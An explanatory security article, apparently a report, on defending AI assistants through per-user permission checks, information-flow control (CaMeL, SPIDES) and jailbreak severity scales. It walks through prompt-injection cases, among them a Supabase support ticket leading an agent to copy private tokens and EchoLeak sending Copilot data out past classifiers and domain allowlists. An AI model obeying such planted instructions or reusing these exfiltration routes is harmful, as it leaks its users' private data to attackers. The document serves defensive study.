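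The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is level 0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

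In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, finding the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high on the first criterion, capability gain, so the other three scores would have counted. Today the same output puts the jailbreak at level 0, even if a beginner could repeat it with a single prompt found online.

The Amazon jailbreak would probably also start at level 0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. That is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale within weeks of making the same argument to the government. The scale would have given the two sides specific things to test, but it would not have settled the dispute by itself, because they would still have had to agree on which models to compare and whether the technique could do more than the report showed.

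### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale, with the same moving baseline. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December 2026. It advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, which gives these descriptions of the lowest and highest scores:

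| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
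| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The Forum combines them into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the result. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. Tom's Hardware noticed that the new draft strongly resembles Anthropic's July draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the new one.

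Both scales help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a moving baseline can understate the capability gain when several companies have the same weakness. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day and one technique breaks both. Each company could rate its own jailbreak's capability gain as zero, because the attacker could use the other company's model instead. Yet the two releases together have given the attacker an ability he did not have the day before. To avoid this, assessors would have to leave other recently jailbroken models out of the comparison.

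The scales also rate how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's skills, which may have little relation to the harm it causes in a particular product. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. For example, someone who tricks a shop's AI assistant into revealing another customer's address has gained no new ability to attack computers, so the jailbreak might score zero for capability gain. The Forum warns that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still cause harm, and leaves such cases to ordinary security practice.

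## A customer-support assistant whose tools check the user's rights

Permission checks in the tools can stop a shop's assistant from revealing one customer's address to another, even if every jailbreak works. A hypothetical online shop has 50,000 customers and an assistant that answers questions about orders and issues refunds. Each customer has one record containing their name, address and orders. The shop could build the assistant's tools in two ways.

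### Two designs for the same assistant

Suppose a customer called Maria logs in and asks where her parcel is. In both designs, the model requests a record and the shop's software fetches it.

In design A, the software connects to the database with the shop's system credential, which can read every customer's record. The model fills in the customer number, and the system prompt tells it to enter only the logged-in customer's number. If Maria asks an honest question, the model enters her number and she gets her answer. But if she talks the model into entering a stranger's number, the software fetches the stranger's record, because the database checks only the shop's credential.

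In design B, the request has no space for a customer number. The model asks for the current customer's orders, and the software takes her identity from the login session, which the shop's server created when she entered her password. The software passes this identity to the database, where the shop has attached a rule to the table of orders:

a row is visible only if its customer number equals the session's customer number.

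Database programmers call this row-level security. The database applies the condition to every query made on Maria's behalf, including a badly written one. She can still give the model a stranger's order number, and the model may pass it on, but the database returns nothing. The assistant should then answer as it would for an order that doesn't exist, so that she can't find out which order numbers are real.

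Honest customers would notice no difference between the two designs, so a shop that tested its assistant only with ordinary questions could launch design A without realising anything was wrong.

### A thousand attempts on each design

Suppose that an attempt to make the model look up other customers succeeds with probability p = 0.001, and that an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts. By the retry formula, he has a 63.2% chance of at least one success. If one success opens all the other customers' records, the expected number exposed in design A is

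49,999 × (1 − 0.999^1000) ≈ 31,600.

This is an average over two very different outcomes, since the shop loses either every record or none. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Records exposed in design A, on average | Records exposed in design B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 500 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | about 4,800 | 0 |
| 0.001 | about 31,600 | 0 |
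| 1 | 49,999 | 0 |

Even if the model were a hundred times harder to jailbreak, design A would still expose about 500 records on average, while design B would expose none even if the model did whatever any customer asked.

Design A does best when its tool returns only one record per request, because 1,000 attempts at p = 0.001 then expose one customer's record on average. This restriction helps much less once the attacker finds wording that works repeatedly. If the wording worked 30% of the time, the average for reused prompts in the 2024 Best-of-N study, the attacker could collect every record with about 167,000 requests. At a rate limit of one request per second, that would take about two days.

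The shop could also keep design A and add a classifier to block replies that contain other people's data. If the classifier caught 99% of the successful attempts, independently of the model's own refusals, p would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001, the value in the table's top row. However, an address looks much the same whether it belongs to Maria or to a stranger. To tell them apart, the classifier would need data on who is logged in and whose record the address came from. Ordinary code with the same data can compare the two and get the correct answer every time.

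The zeros for design B assume that the shop has written its rule correctly. A mistake could expose records to any customer who asks for them, without a jailbreak. But such mistakes are easier to find than weaknesses in a model. A tester can log in as one customer, request another's order and see whether the check works. Repeating the request gives the same result, so the retry formula doesn't apply, and an attacker has to find a route that the check doesn't cover.

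### The payoff as a difference between sets

Let S be the set of records and actions that the tools' credential permits, and let U be the set that the user may read or perform without the assistant. In data and actions, the most that a jailbreak can give the user is

S \ U,

which means everything in S that is not in U. For reading records in design A, S contains all 50,000 and U contains only Maria's, so the difference is the other 49,999. In design B, the software uses only the rights that the credential and Maria have in common, S ∩ U. The payoff is then

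(S ∩ U) \ U = ∅,

the empty set. The size of S makes no difference to this result, and neither does the model's behaviour.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. The shop's designer could imagine a web page, open to every customer, with a button for each tool. In design A, the page would let any customer read the whole customer database. In design B, the button for reading orders would do the same as the shop's existing order history page.

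The formula covers only data and actions, so the shop still needs the other layers to stop a customer from using the assistant to write phishing e-mails. It also works only if the attacker is the user. Someone who plants instructions in text that Maria's assistant reads can make it act with her rights, and the permission check will pass.

### The confused deputy

Hardy named Design A's weakness in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a nearly true story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the operating system let it write to any file in the directory that held those statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory.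 One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

Every program had worked as intended. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights instead. The compiler was acting as the customer's deputy while using its own authority, and it could not determine which authority applied to which file. The model in design A is in the same position when it uses the shop's credential to look up a record for Maria.

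The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for his output file, and he had none for the billing file. Design B instead uses conventional access control, in which the database looks up what Maria may see. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different. Either would work for a tool as simple as the shop's.

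David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he doubts that anyone can fix the confusion inside the model. He compares this confusion with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database always treats the text as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data through one channel.

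SQL injection was common for years before websites adopted the fix. David C puts its peak at around 2010 and worries that companies are now adding language models to their products just as carelessly. He recommends safeguards outside the model that always apply the same rule, and suggests a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. The shop can follow this advice and keep its assistant, because the rule it needs is easy to write as code.

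### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles behind design B predate Hardy's story and come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Bartoli, in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, calls complete mediation the core of access control today.

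How much access least privilege allows depends on how the designer defines the assistant's job. Over a year, the shop's assistant may serve all 50,000 customers, so a designer could argue that it needs access to all their records. But in any one conversation it helps one customer and needs only that customer's record. Design A follows the principle for the application as a whole if, for example, its credential can read orders but not staff salaries, while Design B applies the principle to each conversation.

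OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, makes the same distinction in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), which divides the problem into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A shop's ready-made order tool might have excessive functionality, such as the ability to delete orders, which the assistant doesn't need. Removing that function would still leave design A's excessive permissions. OWASP gives an almost identical example of that flaw, in which a tool that should serve one user connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's files. Autonomy becomes excessive when the assistant can take a serious step, such as issuing a large refund, without anyone else's approval.

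OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the specific user's rights and having the systems that hold the data check those rights, instead of leaving the decision to the model. The 2026 edition of its list of risks ranks excessive agency third, after prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

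### Where the user's identity comes from

Design B fails if the model can choose the identity that the database checks. For example, a programmer might add a field for the customer's number so that one tool can serve several products. The database rule would still compare the two numbers correctly, but a jailbroken model could supply a stranger's number and pass the comparison. The shop would then be back to design A, even though the rule would look reassuring in an inspection.

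The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its *Security Best Practices* covers a less obvious version of this mistake. A tool that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, may create a handle (a reference number for the basket) and give it to the model to send back with the next request. An attacker who guesses another customer's handle could then open that customer's basket. *Security Best Practices* forbids tools from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that the server store each handle with a user identity taken from a verified login token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. Random handles are harder to guess than consecutive ones, but the identity check protects the basket even if an attacker guesses correctly.

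A token here is a string of characters that an authorisation server issues after the user logs in and approves access. The shop's software sends the token with every request to the tool, which uses it to identify the user. The model never needs to read the token, so a jailbreak can't change or reveal it.

Using MCP does not guarantee design B, because the protocol does not inherently give a tool the identity of the user who made a request, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*. A token can carry this information, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets developers leave authorisation out. Under the same rules, tools that communicate through a local program's standard input and output should take their credentials from the computer's own settings. This is reasonable for a developer who works alone, but if the shop did the same for its public assistant,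 all 50,000 customers would share one credential.

### Records that bypass the check

A single tool that lacks a check can expose the data. The shop might protect its table of orders but forget the tool that fetches invoices, which contain the same names and addresses. If the shop has 20 tools and each has an independent 1% chance of lacking a check, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A rule in the database reduces this risk because it covers every tool that reads the table, including any added later. But it doesn't protect copies of the data elsewhere, such as invoices in a separate file store.

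Such copies are common in search tools. Suppose the assistant searches old support conversations for problems similar to Maria's. If the search returns the ten closest matches from all customers, other customers' conversations are in the model's input, even if the system prompt includes an instruction to use only Maria's. A jailbreak can then extract them without another request to the database, so the software has to remove them before the model receives the results.

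The search should preferably exclude other customers' conversations before ranking the matches. If it first chose the ten closest conversations out of everyone's and then removed other customers', Maria would often get no results. Searching only her own conversations and the shop's public help pages is equally safe and more useful. But the assistant then can't use the solution to another customer's problem unless the staff turn it into a help page without personal details.

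Caches cause a similar problem. A cache keeps the results of recent requests so that the software needn't repeat the work. If it stores an answer under the question "Where is my latest order?", the next customer who asks the same question may get Maria's answer. The database checked Maria's request correctly, but the second customer's request never reaches it. The software should store each answer under the customer's identity as well as the question.

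The same applies to any memory that the assistant keeps between conversations. Training is harder to control. If the shop trained its model on old support conversations, the model might learn some customers' details, and the database cannot withhold details that are already in the model's parameters.

### Delegating rights to other services

To find Maria's parcel, the shop's tool may have to contact a courier, whose computers have no record of her login at the shop. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, prohibits the tool from simply forwarding her shop token to the courier. A tool server must accept only tokens issued for its own use, and it must contact the courier with a separate token issued by the courier's authorisation server.

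Each token therefore works at only one service. If the courier accepted tokens meant for the shop, someone who stole one from the courier could use it to open Maria's account at the shop. Forwarding tokens also makes incidents harder to investigate, because requests may appear in the courier's logs under the wrong source. The Model Context Protocol also recommends that tokens expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen one can be used.

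A separate token solves only part of the problem, because the courier probably issues it to the shop rather than to Maria. The token may then give access to every parcel the shop has sent, which recreates the confused deputy problem at the courier. The shop's tool should therefore get the tracking number from Maria's own order and never accept one from the model.

Tokens can also carry scopes, which specify the kinds of action they permit. A token with only a scope for reading orders can't be used to issue refunds. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects it and can name the missing scope. The software may then ask the user to approve wider access. However, a scope for reading orders does not specify whose orders, so the server still has to check whether the user may access each record. Asking the user to approve wider access doesn't defend against a jailbreak,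 because the user is the attacker and will approve it.

### Refunds

Refunds need a different rule, because customers can't issue them directly. In the payoff formula, a refund on Maria's own order is in S, because the assistant's tools can issue it, but not in U, because the website doesn't let her issue it herself. Checking that the order is hers would stop her from getting a refund on a stranger's order, but not on a television she intends to keep. A rule that the assistant may do only what she could do herself would block all refunds.

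The shop therefore has to replace U with the set of actions that its own policy entitles her to:

| Action | The tools' credential permits it | Maria can do it herself | The shop's policy entitles her to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her own order | yes | yes | yes |
| Read a stranger's order | yes | no | no |
| Refund an item she has returned | yes | no | yes |
| Refund an item she is keeping | yes | no | no |

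The refund tool can test this entitlement in ordinary code. It confirms that the order is Maria's, that she paid for it, and that the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel within the time allowed. It also limits the refund to

amount paid − amount already refunded,

and sends the money to the card she paid with. The model can ask for a refund but has no say in whether the tool grants it. If Maria jailbreaks the model, she can get only the refund that she was owed anyway.

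Simultaneous requests can get around this limit. Suppose Maria paid $80 and sends two requests for a full refund at the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, both will pass and the shop will pay her $160. The database must therefore check the balance and record the refund as a single step.

Some entitlements depend on facts that the shop's computers don't hold. If Maria claims that a vase arrived broken, the only evidence may be her description and a photograph. If the model judges that evidence, its decision becomes part of the permission check, and repeated attempts to persuade it can succeed again. A person could judge the claim instead, but people also make mistakes and cost more.

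The shop can limit its losses without making the model more reliable. Suppose the model may approve damage claims of up to $20, once a year for each customer, and staff decide the rest. If 500 customers, or 1% of the total, cheated, the shop would lose at most $10,000 a year, even if the model approved every false claim it could. If the shop receives 200 claims a day and each takes three minutes to review, staff would need ten hours to decide them all. If three-quarters are for $20 or less, staff need only two and a half hours for the others. A dishonest customer could open more accounts, but would have to make a real purchase with each one before claiming.

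OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and in one of its examples the user checks every e-mail before the assistant sends it. The user's approval works when the danger comes from the model's mistakes or from a third party. For refunds, the approval has to come from the shop's staff, since the customer may be cheating. OWASP also suggests rate limits on tools, but only to reduce the damage.

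### Honest customers and failed requests

Permission checks also produce false refusals. If Maria's brother orders her a present, the assistant can't tell her when it will arrive, because the order is in his name. A human employee might ask a few questions and help her. The shop could add a rule that lets recipients see the delivery date but not the price, but somebody has to think of each exception and write it correctly.

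Customers who order without an account are harder to check because they have no login session. The shop could send a code to the e-mail address on the order and start a temporary session once the customer enters it. This would be only as secure as the customer's e-mail account. The permission check also can't distinguish Maria from a thief who has her password, although the thief could read her orders on the website without the assistant.

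Building design B also takes work. In an older shop, every program may connect to the database through one shared account, and programmers would have to pass the customer's identity through all of them. Once built, the design takes little effort to run, because comparing two customer numbers takes far less computation than running a classifier on the conversation.

Failed requests are also useful evidence for account monitoring. David C recommends recording tool calls as well as the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine their method and failed calls can expose the early stages. In design B, one request for a stranger's order might be a typing error, but 50 in an afternoon from the same account are much harder to explain innocently. The shop can investigate without having exposed those orders, whereas design A would have returned a record for each request.

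### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, a team at General Analysis showed the risk of giving an assistant more rights than the people whose text it reads. The team used MCP software from Supabase, a company that provides databases for websites and apps. The software lets an AI assistant query those databases.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database with a credential that bypasses all row-level security. One ticket, from an attacker, contains hidden instructions. The assistant may follow them and copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

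This was a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, but the assistant had the same excess rights as in design A. The attacker, a customer, could see only his own tickets, but his text reached an assistant that could read the whole database.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that the scenario works but disputes part of the description. The company says its software does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, although the server may run with higher privileges and did so here. The two accounts differ mainly in wording. The rules applied to ordinary users but did not restrict the credential that the assistant used. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through its MCP software, so the case is evidence of a weakness rather than of harm.

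Supabase had already tried to make the model resist such instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings not to obey commands inside them, tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

It also offers a read-only mode, which prevents the assistant from changing the database and so from copying secrets into a ticket. Supabase now recommends this setting by default and enforces it by running queries as a database user who lacks write permission. Because the database enforces the restriction, it holds even if an attacker persuades the model to ignore it. But the assistant can still read private data, and an attacker may find another way to get it out. Willison considered the risk enormous even in read-only mode.

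Supabase's main advice is never to connect an AI agent to live customer data. Developers can usually work on a copy with invented or anonymised records, but a customer-support assistant has to read real orders, so the shop needs per-user checks. The company also recommends that a person approve each tool call, but warns that people get tired of this and stop reading what they approve. In September 2025, Supabase was planning a version of its tools that would use a database's existing permissions and row-level rules, which is closer to design B.

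Giving the assistant exactly the developer's rights would not necessarily have prevented the leak, because the developer may well have been entitled to read the private table. David C favours a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's. While the assistant had the attacker's ticket in front of it, it could then have used only

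S ∩ U(developer) ∩ U(ticket's author),

which does not include the private table. The rule becomes restrictive when the assistant reads tickets from 20 customers at once, since there may be almost nothing that all 20 are allowed to see. The assistant could still summarise the tickets for the developer, but it would need a fresh start, without the tickets in its context, before it could safely use the developer's wider rights.

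## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the limits of permission checks

The per-user check protects the shop because the attacker is the customer whose rights the database checks. It protects much less when the attacker is someone else, as security researchers demonstrated in 2025 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching whatever she can open, including her mailbox, her files and her company's shared documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered that an outsider could plant instructions in an e-mail to her. If Copilot retrieved that e-mail while answering one of her questions, it could follow the instructions, pick out sensitive information and send it to the attacker without her clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

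*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, explains that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, such as the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. As far as the researchers knew, company administrators had no setting that could have prevented it. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

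Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair, and attributed the delay partly to the problem being new.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, who did not need to do anything. Aim knew of no victims, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because Copilot runs on its servers. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, because Copilot could hide where its instructions came from.

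The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past several layers of defence in Copilot: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter on links to outside sites and a list of approved internet domains. Office e-mail is full of instructions from one person to another, so a classifier has trouble picking out the few meant for an assistant.

### The victim's rights

Every permission check could pass during this attack, because Copilot opened only what the employee was allowed to read. It was a confused deputy, using her authority on an outsider's behalf.

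The payoff formula for the shop needs one change to cover this case. As before, S is what the assistant's credential permits and U is what the user may read. Let A be what the attacker may already read. With a per-user check in place, the most he can gain is

(S ∩ U) \ A.

In the shop, the attacker is the user, so A equals U and he gains access to nothing new. An outsider has no access to the company's documents, so he can gain access to everything the assistant can open for the victim (S ∩ U).

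The per-user permission check still limits the damage. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with 2,000 private documents and access to the same 5,000 shared ones. One successful attack could expose all 2,005,000 documents without the check, but at most 7,000 with it. However, the attacker can write to every employee, and if the attack works on 100 of them, it exposes up to 205,000 documents.

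Ravia argues that an e-mail from outside a company should not be able to draw on the company's internal data. David C's preferred rule, under which the assistant's rights drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, would enforce this. But most office workers receive mail from outside and want an assistant that can compare a supplier's message with the contract on file. Under this rule, Copilot couldn't open the contract while the message was in its context.

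### Harm within the user's own rights

Permission checks also have limits when nobody has planted any instructions. An administrator may be entitled to reset every password in the company, so checking her rights rules out almost nothing. The same problem arises when a coding agent runs on a developer's computer with his credentials. If he is allowed to delete the customer database, the check will let the agent delete it too, whether the agent is following a planted instruction or making a mistake. Gruss told Goldman that Aim had run malicious code on developers' machines in earlier research on coding agents.

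Some permissions were too broad long before companies started using the assistant. Suppose that in 2018 a manager shared a folder of salary records with the whole company because that was the quickest way to send it to two colleagues. No one else opened it because they didn't know it existed. Years later, an employee asks the assistant what her team earns, and it finds the folder. The permission check correctly allows this because she has access, so she doesn't need a jailbreak.

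A thief with a stolen password also passes every permission check. He can then ask Copilot to list every unpaid invoice and who approves each one, instead of searching thousands of messages for something valuable.

An assistant's speed can turn permitted actions into a serious leak. Suppose a recruiter is allowed to open any of 30,000 applicants' files. If she opens 200 a day by hand, copying them all takes 150 working days, and somebody may well notice. An assistant that fetches two files a second can copy them all in about four hours. The company gave her access to every file assuming she would open them one at a time, but the permission check tests each request separately and doesn't limit the total.

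Finally, permission checks do not stop a model from answering a request for help making a nerve agent, because the model can write harmful text without using a tool. The remaining defences are safety training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and account monitoring.

### Narrower rights for each task

A company can give the assistant fewer rights than its user has. If a lawyer asks for a summary of one contract, the software can issue a temporary credential that opens only that contract. An instruction planted in the contract then can't make the assistant search her mailbox. Supabase's advice to keep AI agents away from live customer data follows the same principle.

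The difficulty is deciding which access rights a task requires. The answer is obvious for "summarise this contract", but "find out why this client is unhappy" could involve almost any message or file. If the rights are too narrow, the assistant has to stop and ask for more. If a model chooses the rights, it should do so before it reads anything an outsider could have written.

Old permissions also need cleaning up, which is slow. A company with 40,000 shared folders would need 2,000 hours to review them at three minutes each. It can start with the folders open to everyone, but some people will lose access they use, and the company will have to restore it.

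Limiting how much data the tool returns helps against both a dishonest employee and a thief. If it returned at most 500 applicants' files a day, the recruiter's copying would take 60 days instead of four hours. The limit would occasionally delay honest work, such as moving all the files to a new system, until someone approved an exception.

### Confirmations and limits on destinations

As with the shop's refunds, asking the user to confirm a payment helps against a third party but not against a dishonest user or a thief who has her password. A very large payment may therefore need a second employee's approval. Each confirmation also takes time and adds to the fatigue that Supabase warns about.

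EchoLeak also exposes a gap in this defence. Copilot only searched for information and wrote a reply, and products do not normally ask users to confirm those actions.

Companies can instead restrict where data may go. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This kind of theft needs all three. An office assistant is of little use without private data and can hardly avoid text from outsiders, so it is usually easiest to stop the assistant from sending data out.

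Microsoft had tried to close this route for leaking data, but the stolen data left through an approved Microsoft domain, where a service could forward it to the attacker. A list of approved destinations therefore works only if none of them forwards data elsewhere. It also can't stop a leak within one destination, such as when an assistant copies a customer's address from her account page into a public review on the same website. The stricter the list, the more often employees will need permission to deal with a new supplier or use a new service.

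### CaMeL's two models

A list of destinations applies the same rule to all data, although a press release may go anywhere and a salary record may not. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies this idea to AI agents and combines it with Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

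Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Bob the notes from Monday's meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in the team chat. A planning model reads only her request and the descriptions of the available tools, never the notes or the chat. It writes a short program that fetches the notes and the chat, finds the address and sends the message.

Ordinary software then runs the program. At the step that finds the address, the software gives the chat to a second model, which has no tools. If an attacker has planted instructions in the chat, this model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. But it can't add a step to the program, such as a search of the employee's mailbox.

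That still leaves the wrong address. Every value in the program therefore carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software applies a written policy to these labels. If a message combines several pieces of data, a policy can require that

destination ∈ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ,

where each R is the set of permitted readers of one piece. If only the team may read Monday's notes, the software refuses to send them to the attacker's address, however convincing the planted text was.

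This design should stop an attack like EchoLeak in two ways. The outsider's e-mail would never reach the model that plans the work, and internal documents would keep their labels when the assistant tried to send them out. The second protection works only if the software applies its policy to everything that can leave the system, including the reply on the user's screen.

### CaMeL's cost in completed tasks

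Published assessments differ considerably on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of AI agents, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger reduction. In its version of AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

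A test with newer models gives a clearer comparison with and without the defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 tasks about industrial equipment, with a coordinating agent that delegated work to specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the reduction.

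Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before any data arrives. An ordinary agent that finds that a file is missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already covers that case. The design is particularly unsuited to a request such as "do everything on the list my manager e-mailed me", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

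Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness in how CaMeL agents work together. In one experiment, a coordinating agent had a second agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and a third send a summary to a colleague. Instructions planted in the database led the third agent to e-mail the details to an outsider as well. The first two agents had kept the planted text away from their planning models. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted.

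The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes such data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. This cost another 3.2 points of completed tasks on average. In a second test, they made 949 attempts to hijack each model with planted instructions:

| Defence | Average success of planted instructions |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
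| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate without a defence comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On this evidence alone, a company that uses one of the strongest models would lose a substantial share of completed tasks by using CaMeL and gain very little security. But the attacks did not adapt to the model, and the researchers note that large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model. CaMeL's main benefit is that its protection depends much less on the model's own ability to resist attacks.

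These figures measure only the separation of planning from untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies on who may receive data because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. With the policies on, the agents would probably have completed fewer tasks or asked for help more often.

The separation is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model plan in advance for every screen the agent might encounter. A typical plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could use a disguised advertisement to steer the agent down a harmful branch already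 in the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues try to reduce a different problem. CaMeL applies its policies as each step runs, so a long task may fail after most of the work is done. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before a computer is disconnected from the network, CaMeLoT can detect that a plan lacks this step and send it back for repair. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

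### SPIDES and the number of approvals

Another way to complete more tasks is to let the planning model read untrusted data when it needs to, and restrict what it can do afterwards. Microsoft researchers took this approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system hides the result of a tool call only if reading it would tighten the restrictions on the model. It can reveal the hidden data later, but the tighter restrictions then apply.

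Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, extend this approach to agents that use a web browser. The owner of each trusted website labels the parts of its pages. On a shop's page, for example, the price would be trusted, a customer's review untrusted, and the saved card number readable only by the user and the shop. When an action would only send data, the software allows it without asking if

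no untrusted text influenced the action, or the destination may read all the data.

An action that could use the user's account on a trusted website, such as placing an order, must meet the first condition. If an action breaks the rule that applies to it, the software asks the user for approval.

The researchers tested SPIDES with five recent models on 28 invented websites. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker dictates everything a model writes once it has read untrusted text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded. An earlier defence, which asks for approval only when data moves between websites, let through 53% to 73% of the attacks. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed more tasks than an agent with no defence, partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages that would otherwise have triggered the provider's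 safety classifiers.

Much of the remaining burden falls on the user, who had to give an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. At that rate, someone who delegates 30 tasks a day would answer about 55 approval requests. The test assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. If a real user wrongly approved one unsafe request in 20, an attacker who could trigger 20 such requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

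The labels also take work to maintain, and a wrong one can expose data or block legitimate tasks. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many websites already provide for blind users. But a website's owner has to know which parts of each page strangers can write, and keep the labels correct as the page changes.

Rules of this kind protect users from other people's text but give little protection against the users themselves. If a dishonest employee tells the agent to send a customer list to her private account, no untrusted text has influenced the request, so SPIDES allows it. A company could write a stricter rule that blocks her, but that rule would sometimes block an honest colleague with a good reason to send the list.

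### Matching the defences to the situation

The choice of defences therefore depends on who is attacking and what the assistant can reach for them:

| Situation | Example | What a per-user permission check does | Defences that bear most of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
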